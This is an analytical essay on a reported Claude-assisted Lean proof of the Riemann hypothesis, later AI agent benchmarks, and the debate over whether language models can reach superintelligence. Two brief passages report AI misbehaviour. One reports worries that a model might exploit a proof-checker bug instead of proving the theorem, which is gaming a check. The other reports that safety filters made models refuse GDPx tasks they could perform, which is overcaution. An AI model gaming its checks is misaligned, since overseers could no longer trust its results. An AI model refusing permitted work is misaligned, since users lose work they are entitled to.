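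The main danger with a proof this long is that it proves something other than the intended theorem. Somebody could alter the definition of the zeta function, or add an axiom that assumes the conclusion. But Mathlib already had a formal statement of the hypothesis, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described the year before in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. Volunteers copied it into a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Sutherland, now checking another result, published a log from MIT. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the log shows that all 175,187 modules passed and that the five main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms.

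A second danger is a bug in the checker. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers that year, as AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem, though Breitner had not seen one do so without being told to. He built con-leche, a checker with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem, provided the usual set theory is sound. Con-leche accepted Alpöge's proof, as did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages, so a false proof would have had to get past all of them.

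*Гипотеза Римана* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, reports that one re-check with Lean's own kernel was still running on 22 November, although the joint statement had already listed that kernel among the programs that accepted the proof. The article adds that the checks in Sutherland's log also cover a generalized version of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, but not the versions for wider classes of functions.

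By early December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award Alpöge its $1 million prize for a solution. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era." The rules also require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*. No journal had published a full account that people can read, so the prize cannot be awarded before late 2028. The delay is due more to the institute's rules than to doubt about the proof, which Bridson called historic.

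### Who did what, and what nobody yet understands

Alpöge wrote in a four-page note that he had two ideas, one of them new, that already worked together in a simpler "toy" setting. He guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the Riemann hypothesis, and after that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced" him. Techno-Science reports that the collaboration lasted about six weeks.

The argument comes from Sergei Stepanov's proof of a related result about curves over finite number systems. Stepanov's method limits the number of points on a curve by constructing a function that has a high-order zero at each one, as x⁵ does at x = 0. If the function can have at most 1,000 zeros, counted with their orders, and each point accounts for 10 of them, there are at most 100 points. The order of a zero depends on derivatives, but whole numbers have no obvious derivative.

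In the new proof, a chain of operations called theta lifts takes over that role. Each lift turns one highly symmetric function into another with different symmetries. For a sum over primes and their powers up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, or a thousand when *X* is a million. Alpöge named this as the step that would most astonish other mathematicians.

It has not yet enlightened them. An expert told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that the note read as if an insane person had written it, and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. Alpöge himself said that he had released the argument before mastering much of the mathematics around it, according to Mint (2026). Brian Conrad of Stanford called that "frankly completely outrageous" in an article quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*

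The length of the proof is a poor measure of its depth. Datta reports that one team cut it to about 76,000 lines, which would make more than 99% of the original unnecessary. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has published a draft explanation for other mathematicians.

How much credit belongs to the model is also uncertain, and checking a proof in Lean does not show who thought of its steps. Quanta notes that this result, unlike other recent ones from AI, seems to have needed the expertise of its human guide. Steven Strogatz of Cornell compared Alpöge and Claude to a skilled jockey on a very fast horse. Most of the evidence for how they divided the work is Alpöge's own account, and Anthropic declined to comment for Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*.

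### Whether the proof is superhuman

The result surprised forecasters. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that superforecasters had put the chance of another Millennium Prize problem being solved by the end of 2026 at 10%. A month before the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested that people and AI might prove the hypothesis by 2050. Eliezer Yudkowsky called the result the only one in mathematics that people had named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

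The result may still be within human reach. On the same day, the independent mathematician Alessandro Masullo released a 900-page draft of a different proof, written without AI over almost 12 years. Conrad, who supervised his doctorate, found it credible and without major gaps, although Masullo said it was not fit for submission. If the draft holds up, the AI-assisted proof shows a huge advantage in speed, but not that AI can do something people can't. In Bostrom's terms, it would be evidence of speed superintelligence rather than quality superintelligence.

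Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, draws a much broader conclusion in an essay quoted in Raj (2026), *Superintelligence is arriving*. He argues that the hardest problems on the AIME mathematics exam, which OpenAI's o3 began solving in December 2024, already demanded more intellectual ability than most engineers and business people need at work. In his view, models still lacked knowledge of particular fields, context and practical skill, and two years of progress on those weaknesses made them useful for coding and cybersecurity. Now that AI has helped solve what may be the hardest problem people have ever set, he thinks what remains is "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation." He adds that AI research is less demanding than the Riemann hypothesis, so models will be intelligent enough to automate all of it.

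The weak step is assuming that tasks have the same order of difficulty for people and machines. A person who can prove a great theorem can usually learn to run a small project, but this may not hold for machines. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that a model's ability to prove theorems doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and code, so it could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

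Proving a conjecture also differs from inventing a theory. Riemann had posed the question, generations of mathematicians had shown why it mattered, and Mathlib contained an exact statement of what had to be proved. Someone inventing a theory has to decide which questions and definitions are worth having, and no program can check that choice.

The distinction is not absolute, because proving a hard conjecture may require new mathematics. Tao said in March that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expected a proof to need a new kind of mathematics, or a new connection between separate areas. In October, an OpenAI model proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. In the Hindustan Times article *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford said that this earlier proof combined many ideas that people had already toyed with,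 while the new proof looked completely different to him at first glance. Mathematicians will be better able to judge whether the new proof contains a theory or only a very long and clever combination of known tools when they can read it.

### Real tasks inside OpenAI and Google

Wang's claim is easier to test on work that is difficult because it requires know-how and getting systems to work together. In November 2026, Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compared forecasts with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on how often AI completes their own staff's tasks. Naam found that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had raised the OpenAI figure to allow for failures caused by ambiguous or impossible requests and by faulty tools.

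Naam then used Epoch index scores to predict METR's time horizon at 80% success. The predicted horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's, which puts them at roughly nine and six hours. *AI 2027*, a well-known 2025 forecast, had overestimated the real figures by a factor of more than 100. He also found that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

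Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, while a company's researchers know their own code and may finish the same task up to ten times faster. Naam acknowledges this but replies that the gap is much larger than tenfold. Still, if the full factor of ten applies, a factor of between three and four remains unexplained.

The horizon also depends on the choice of an 80% success rate. OpenAI's figures suggest a horizon of two or three hours at 50% success, about ten times the horizon at 80%. On METR's tasks, the ratio is only about five. Success seems to depend less on a task's length in real work than on METR's tasks, presumably because a vague request or a missing password can ruin a short task as easily as a long one.

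The slow growth is harder to interpret, because people may give AI harder work as it improves. Suppose a model completes 90% of routine one-hour tasks and 40% of difficult ones, and staff give it four routine tasks for every difficult one, so it succeeds on 80% overall. A better model completes 95% of the routine tasks and 55% of the difficult ones, but staff now trust it with equal numbers of each. Its overall success rate is 75%, so it looks worse although it has improved on both kinds. Researchers could correct for this by having each new model repeat a fixed sample of old tasks.

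These objections weaken Naam's estimate of the trend more than his main point. An agent that fails one in five short tasks needs close supervision, however good it is at mathematics. His figures also fit Wang's description of what is missing. Naam and Wang disagree about how quickly the missing parts will arrive, and a few months of company data can't settle that.

### GDPx and other tests of paid work

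The research company SemiAnalysis announced GDPx, a test of AI agents, on 2 November 2026. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, the test covers 11 fields, including chip design, biology, finance, law and software engineering. Agents have up to eight hours per task and work in realistic settings, such as a finance task where they must find what they need among thousands of files. Where possible, each model used its own company's agent software. The last column of the table shows the average cost of a task divided by the success rate.

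| Model | Tasks completed | Average cost per task | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% | $51.41 | About $430 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10.9% | $16.29 | About $150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% | $53.99 | About $560 |

Every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance.

Fourteen start-ups that sell training data to AI companies wrote the tasks. They know where models fail, but they also profit when developers believe that models need more data. If they later sell those developers data similar to the tasks, scores might rise quickly without much change in general ability.

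SemiAnalysis says safety filters lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and that Astra would rank first if cybersecurity, biology and alignment were excluded. It attributes Carbon's lead in biology to looser filters. A system that refuses a task may still be able to do it, so the ranking partly reflects company policy. But the filters can't explain the zeros in law.

GDPx is meant to replace OpenAI's GDPval, which Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) based on the work of 44 occupations. In GDPval, the model has one attempt to produce a document, and the instructions contain everything it needs. Epoch AI's *what do economic value benchmarks tell us* notes that GDPval's tasks take professionals about a day but are less realistic because they are self-contained. The start-ups' tasks are not the only ones on which models have scored low. At the time of Epoch AI's comparison, top scores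 were below 5% on RLI, a test made up of multimedia projects that take people several days.

The contrast with the Riemann proof is partly due to different working conditions. Alpöge used an unreleased model and steered it for weeks on a problem he had chosen, while the GDPx agents were mostly public models that worked alone for hours.

Easy checking also makes a large difference. If each attempt at a proof had a 12% chance of success and the attempts were independent, 20 attempts would produce at least one correct proof about 92% of the time, and Lean could be used to identify it. With 20 legal memos and the same success rate, a lawyer would have to find the two or three good ones. Easy checking makes mathematics a clean test, but it also makes the subject unusually favorable to AI, both in training and in use. METR's latest tests similarly found strong results on checkable tasks and poor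 results on tasks that need judgment.

### From a finished proof to an architecture

A proof like this is better evidence of a system's level than almost any benchmark score, because the problem was famous, fixed in advance and unsolved. It supports a high rating in mathematics, at least for an expert and a model working together. The definitions of superintelligence require a high rating in nearly every field, which the proof does not support.

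The proof can't show which part of the system was responsible. Anthropic hasn't disclosed Claude's architecture, and the model's size, data, post-training and harness could each explain the success. At first it was unclear how much computing power the proof had taken, according to a Washington Post report relayed by Antena 3's *Un matematician spune că a rezolvat cu AI unul dintre marile mistere*. In August, as Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, Claude could not prove the hypothesis but made significant progress on a related problem. Its improvement by November could have come from changes to the model, the computing budget, Alpöge's guidance or all three. OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis in October suggests that the ability doesn't depend on a design that only Anthropic has, though OpenAI doesn't disclose its architecture either.

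Anthropic could learn more by ablation, removing or replacing one part at a time. It could give an earlier Claude model the same notes, tools and computing budget, and run the newer model without Lean's feedback or without Alpöge's guidance. To test the architecture, it would have to train a second model of a different design with the same data and post-training, and give it the same help.

Repeating the experiment on the Riemann hypothesis would require models that have not seen the published proof, so they would need training data from before 20 November 2026 and no internet access. A better plan is to choose a large set of other open problems in advance, write their statements in Lean, and give every design the same budget.

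The problem set would have to be large. If one design solved 20 of 200 problems and another solved 30, the difference would be only about 1.5 standard errors, assuming the results are independent, so luck could plausibly explain it. With 1,000 problems and the same success rates, the difference would be about 3.4 standard errors.

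## The dispute over whether language models are on the path

Researchers who agree on all the results so far can still disagree about whether language models lead to superintelligence. Some expect more compute and training to be enough, while others think superintelligence will require a different kind of system. The oldest skeptical argument is that early success doesn't show whether a method can reach its goal.

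### The monkey and the moon

In the 1960s the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called this mistake the first-step fallacy. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that first-step thinking assumes the last step will succeed, although a serious obstacle may lie in between. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell applied the argument to deep learning in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She noted that people had hailed Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and GPT-3 as steps toward general AI. She also repeated a comparison by Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, that such claims were like saying the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon.

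A monkey that climbs a 20-meter tree does get 20 meters closer to the moon, which is about 384,000 kilometers away. But from the top, it can only climb down and try something else. In the same way, an AI system's current abilities can be closer to superintelligence even if the limit of what it can reach is not.

If language models are on the path to superintelligence, the same method will keep working all the way there. High performance alone is not enough to tell whether it will, because a method that eventually stalls can also produce large gains first. Progress on tasks that developers had not trained for, or on abilities that earlier systems lacked completely, would be better evidence that language models are on the path. An ability that stays at zero while everything else improves would suggest that they are not.

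Current systems offer evidence for both sides. GPT-5 has several abilities that GPT-4 lacked, but still lacks long-term memory storage. GPT-6 Astra mastered unfamiliar games, but every model tested on GDPx failed all the legal tasks.

The usual reply to the first-step argument is that steady gains across unrelated tasks are at least some evidence of a ladder. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the tasks are unrelated. Suppose a large gain in a field has a 90% chance of happening if language models are on a ladder and a 30% chance if they are on a tree. One such gain triples the odds in favor of the ladder, and independent gains in three fields multiply them by 27. But if mathematics, coding and cybersecurity all improved because programs can check the answers, the three gains have a common cause and may together be only slightly stronger evidence than one. Gains in fields where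 no program can check the answers would therefore be more informative, and METR found much weaker results there.

### What each side thinks is missing

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs. He thinks models must learn to predict the world, not text. He told a conference in July 2026 that language models are "completely useless" for real signals such as video or data from industrial sensors, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports from the same event that he considers them a dead end. But he also says they are getting really good at writing code, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*.

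He mainly argues that a model can feasibly predict the next word but not every pixel of the next video frame, because most of what happens in the physical world is unpredictable. His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), predicts an abstract representation of the video that leaves out the unpredictable details.

LeCun adds that a four-year-old's visual cortex has received about 10^14 bytes, or about 1.7 megabytes per second over 16,000 waking hours. That is roughly as much data as all the public text on the internet. People born blind are again the obvious counterexample, because they develop intelligence without this visual data.

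Despite its name, JEPA is mostly a training method. The network inside it can be an ordinary transformer, as in Meta's V-JEPA models. So LeCun could be right about language models even if the transformer is not the problem.

Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, objects that language models stop learning when their developers release them. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview about the pair's new company, Oak Lab, he calls the models' command of language an amazing breakthrough that nobody anticipated, but only "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence." He argues that because the world is vastly more complex than any agent, an agent's knowledge is always a rough approximation, which it has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. He also considers synthetic data a mistake, because a small program can't generate a world as complex as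 the real one.

Developers can't just leave training on, because learning from one new example can damage much of what a network has already learned. Sutton thinks they can fix this by giving each parameter its own learning rate, which the system also learns, so that most parameters barely change. He would also keep adding new units with random starting values, as in his group's continual backprop algorithm, so that the network always has fresh units to learn with.

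In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel summarized the strongest case for this view: language models can't learn on the job, so a new architecture will be needed however large they get. A comment on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* replies that continual learning can be a property of a system rather than of the language model inside it. Astra learned new games efficiently on ARC-AGI-3 through its context and notes, which supports the reply. But a game is far shorter than a job, and notes may not be enough for a skill that takes years to learn.

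Javed expects the new methods to perform worse before they perform better, which he thinks large laboratories can't accept. His prediction about performance could be right, since transformers did worse than LSTMs at small sizes in Amazon's speech study. But the prediction also makes the idea hard to test, because supporters can explain away early failures.

David Silver, who played a central role in AlphaGo and AlphaZero at DeepMind, shares much of Sutton's view. He considers language models fundamentally limited because they depend on human knowledge, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. In an April 2025 paper, he and Sutton predicted that agents would become superhuman by learning mainly from their own experience. AlphaZero is the best precedent, but it learned from games with exact rules and clear results. Outside games, experience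 may be slow and expensive to gather, and success may be hard to define. Developers already train language models with reinforcement learning, so the two approaches overlap.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks need symbolic structure, meaning explicit rules and variables. Someone who understands the rule x + 5 can apply it to any number, while a network may learn it only for numbers like those in its training data. But a language model that writes programs or uses a proof checker already combines a network with symbols, so both Marcus and his opponents can cite its success as support for their views.

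In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus quotes Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as betting on a new architecture "as big of a gain" over transformers as transformers were over LSTMs. Fourteen months earlier, Altman had said that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. Marcus takes the bet as a sign that insiders are losing faith in scaling. That goes too far, because a better architecture would be worth finding even if the present one could reach the goal more slowly. The size of the gain Altman has in mind is unclear, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, but newer designs have mostly improved on the transformer by far less than it improved on the LSTM.

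Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, calls 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. In *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, he says the field is now back in an age of research, "just with big computers." Progress in 2026 fits his view as well as it fits the case for scaling, since OpenAI credits both research and compute for the fall in its models' loss.

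Many researchers at DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI still expect language models to make much more progress. Their best argument is that scaling has kept working, and the article in Transformer finds little hard evidence that it will stop soon. Yudkowsky and Soares think the dispute matters less than either side supposes. In *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, another online supplement to their book, they say it is unclear whether language models can reach superintelligence, but they expect researchers to find new methods if language models can't.

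These views are easier to compare by asking what evidence would count against each of them.

| View | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| LeCun: models must learn to predict the world | A system trained mostly on text learns to drive or do housework with as little practice as a person |
| Sutton: learning must never stop | A model with fixed parameters improves at a job over several years as much as a person does, using only notes and stored records |
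| Silver: experience must replace human data | Outside games, agents that learn mainly from experience remain far behind language models despite similar compute |
| Marcus: symbolic structure is missing | A network without tools reliably applies new rules to inputs far longer than any in its training data |
| Sutskever: research must replace scaling | Much more compute, with the methods of 2025, brings gains as large as before |
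| Altman: another large architectural gain exists | Years of searching, with AI's help, produce only small gains at equal compute |
| Scaling and post-training suffice | A necessary ability stays near zero through several large increases in compute |
| Yudkowsky and Soares: researchers will find a way | A known obstacle survives many years of well-funded work |

The last view is the hardest to refute because it sets no deadline. Several of the other views could be true together. For instance, a transformer that safely updated its own parameters while in use might meet Sutton's objection without a new architecture.

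### The record of predictions

Both optimists and skeptics have made confident predictions that failed. Most of the optimistic forecasts below come from Mitchell's paper. Dreyfus's claim comes from Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), a hostile reply by one of the AI researchers Dreyfus had criticized.

| Date | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Herbert Simon: within 20 years, machines will do any work a person can do | False by 1980 |
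| 1961 | Claude Shannon: a robot not far from those of science fiction within 10 or 15 years | False by 1976 |
| 1967 | Hubert Dreyfus: a computer-controlled arm could not reasonably be expected to move fast enough for ping-pong | Robots played ping-pong by the 1980s |
| 2008 | Shane Legg: human-level AI by the mid-2020s | Disputed, because it depends on the definition |
| 2015 | Mark Zuckerberg: a goal of beating humans at vision, hearing, language and general cognition in five to ten years | Not reached by 2025 |
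| 2019 | Elon Musk: over a million fully self-driving cars within a year | False |
| 2022 | LeCun: no model trained only on text will learn that pushing a table also moves the object on it | Chatbots could answer such questions by 2023 |
| March 2026 | ARC Prize: action efficiency will keep separating people from AI | GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline in September |

Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the old claim that language models "only think in a single pass." Writing out their reasoning lets models get past that limit, as the theory of chain of thought predicts. Some warnings proved more accurate. In 1984 the computer scientist Drew McDermott asked his colleagues to imagine AI funding collapsing five years later, and Mitchell notes that an AI winter did begin about then.

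In 2021 Mitchell listed self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions as technologies that had proved much harder than expected. Progress on the three has since been uneven. ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Waymo's driving system has now covered more than 200 million miles, according to the article in Transformer, but it needed far more practice than a human driver and still makes strange mistakes. General-purpose housekeeping robots are not yet in ordinary use.

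We can't use these lists to judge which side is right more often, because people chose the examples for being memorable or embarrassing. Still, the failed optimistic forecasts were mostly about general ability or driving in all conditions, while the failed skeptical ones were about a single task. We would expect this pattern from the first-step fallacy, because machines keep mastering tasks that people thought were out of reach, while general ability takes longer than planned.

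Early forecasts of superintelligence would also fail if language models were on the path to it but the path was long. So past failures are a reason to distrust confident dates, but they don't show that the present method has a limit. To argue for a limit, a skeptic has to explain what prevents language models from doing something and why more training, written steps or tools can't fix it. In 2022, LeCun named a cause, the lack of physical experience, but he underestimated how much a model can learn about the physical world from text.

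### What the rival programs have published

AMI Labs announced in March 2026 that it had raised $1.03 billion. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* noted that the company had no product and no research results of its own. The closest result was VL-JEPA, a 1.6-billion-parameter model that LeCun and some of AMI's future staff had published in December 2025. It reportedly matched the best 2-billion-parameter models at understanding images while using 2.85 times fewer decoding operations. That is a real reduction if it holds up, but it concerns small models and only the decoding part of the computation.

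Two preprints from LeCun's research group followed in May. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026), David Klindt, LeCun and Randall Balestriero proved that LeJEPA, a version of JEPA, can recover the hidden variables behind its input data, such as the position and speed of an object. The proof requires that these variables follow a Gaussian distribution and that the training data cover the possible states roughly evenly.

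The group tested this on images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. When the training data covered the possible positions evenly, the model's representation accounted for about 95% of the variation in the joint angles. When the data came from an arm pursuing a goal, it accounted for at most 50%. This is a problem for any plan to combine LeCun's approach with Sutton's and Silver's, because an agent that learns by pursuing goals collects this kind of uneven data. The second preprint, a benchmark, found that current world models are brittle.

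The most direct comparison with language models came in October. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, asked when networks trained separately on images and text learn the same picture of the world. In simplified form, a JEPA minimizes

L(f) = E‖f(x) − f(x′)‖² + Ω(f)

Here *x* and *x′* are two views of related scenes, such as two captions of the same photograph, and the network *f* turns each into a vector. The first term is the average squared distance between the two vectors. The second term penalizes the useless solution of giving every input the same vector.

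If each input identifies its scene exactly, the loss depends only on which scenes the training pairs come from, not on whether the inputs are pixels or words. An image network and a text network trained on the same pairs of scenes are therefore solving the same problem. If the solution is unique apart from rotation, both networks learn the same arrangement of scenes, possibly rotated.

Next-token prediction pairs the beginning of a document with its continuation. Both parts share features of the writing, such as word choice, that no photograph contains. Balestriero and LeCun argue that a language model uses part of its representation for these features, which makes that representation less like an image model's.

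One test compared how different networks represent 1,024 matched images and texts. The score is the average share of an item's ten nearest neighbors that two networks have in common, and chance would give about 0.01. Against the image model DINOv2, a text JEPA with 109 million parameters scored 0.184, while the language model Qwen2.5-72B, which is about 660 times larger, scored 0.154.

On the same collection of text, a JEPA needed 21.6 million samples to score 0.109, while next-token prediction needed 900 million to score 0.111. The JEPA used about 42 times fewer samples, but only 14 times fewer tokens. A 14-fold saving in data is still much larger than Olmo Hybrid's twofold saving.

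The saving applies only to agreement with an image model. The text JEPA turns sentences into vectors and can't hold a conversation or write a program. Balestriero and LeCun had to connect image networks to a language model to produce image captions. The comparison is also weak evidence about architecture, because the JEPAs and next-token models differed mainly in their training pairs. The proof doesn't cover networks that predict the result of an action, the kind AMI Labs most wants to build.

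JEPA may end up supplementing language models rather than replacing them. *Semantic Tube Prediction*, a 2026 conference paper by Huang, LeCun and Balestriero, adds a JEPA-style term to a language model's training objective to help the model learn more from the same data. The method assumes that, over short distances, a text follows a nearly straight path through the space of meanings.

Other groups are building world models differently. On 11 November 2026, a university institute in Abu Dhabi released PAN 2, which takes an initial scene and a described action and produces a video of what might happen next. According to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026), PAN 2 predicts changes in an internal representation, as a JEPA does, but then reconstructs the video so that people can compare the prediction with reality. The institute claims advanced results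 on several physical benchmarks, which outsiders can check because it also released the model's parameters and code.

AMI Labs has said less about its products. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report, quotes an AMI Labs executive as saying in September that the company is in a "research and building phase."

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, plans to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence." The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round* describes its funding and aims. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that the company is valued at $5 billion and has hired people from DeepMind and elsewhere. The funding and hires show that investors and researchers take the idea seriously, but they are not evidence that it works. For now, the best evidence for Silver's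 approach is his earlier work on games.

### What experts say when asked

The best-known survey on whether current methods suffice comes from a 2025 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. About 76% of the 475 respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Most respondents worked at universities, and they chose to take part, so they may not represent the researchers who build the largest models. The survey also predates the rapid gains of 2026.

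The wording of the question doesn't show whether respondents think a new architecture is needed. Someone who thinks the transformer must be replaced might well answer "unlikely," but so might someone who expects a transformer to reach AGI once it can keep learning after release, because continual learning is more than scaling. Mitchell cites surveys from 2016 and 2018 in which the median respondent gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by some date between 2040 and 2060, but those surveys covered when it would arrive, not which method would produce it. A more useful survey would have separate questions about more compute, new training methods and new architectures, and would compare the answers of people inside and outside the leading laboratories.
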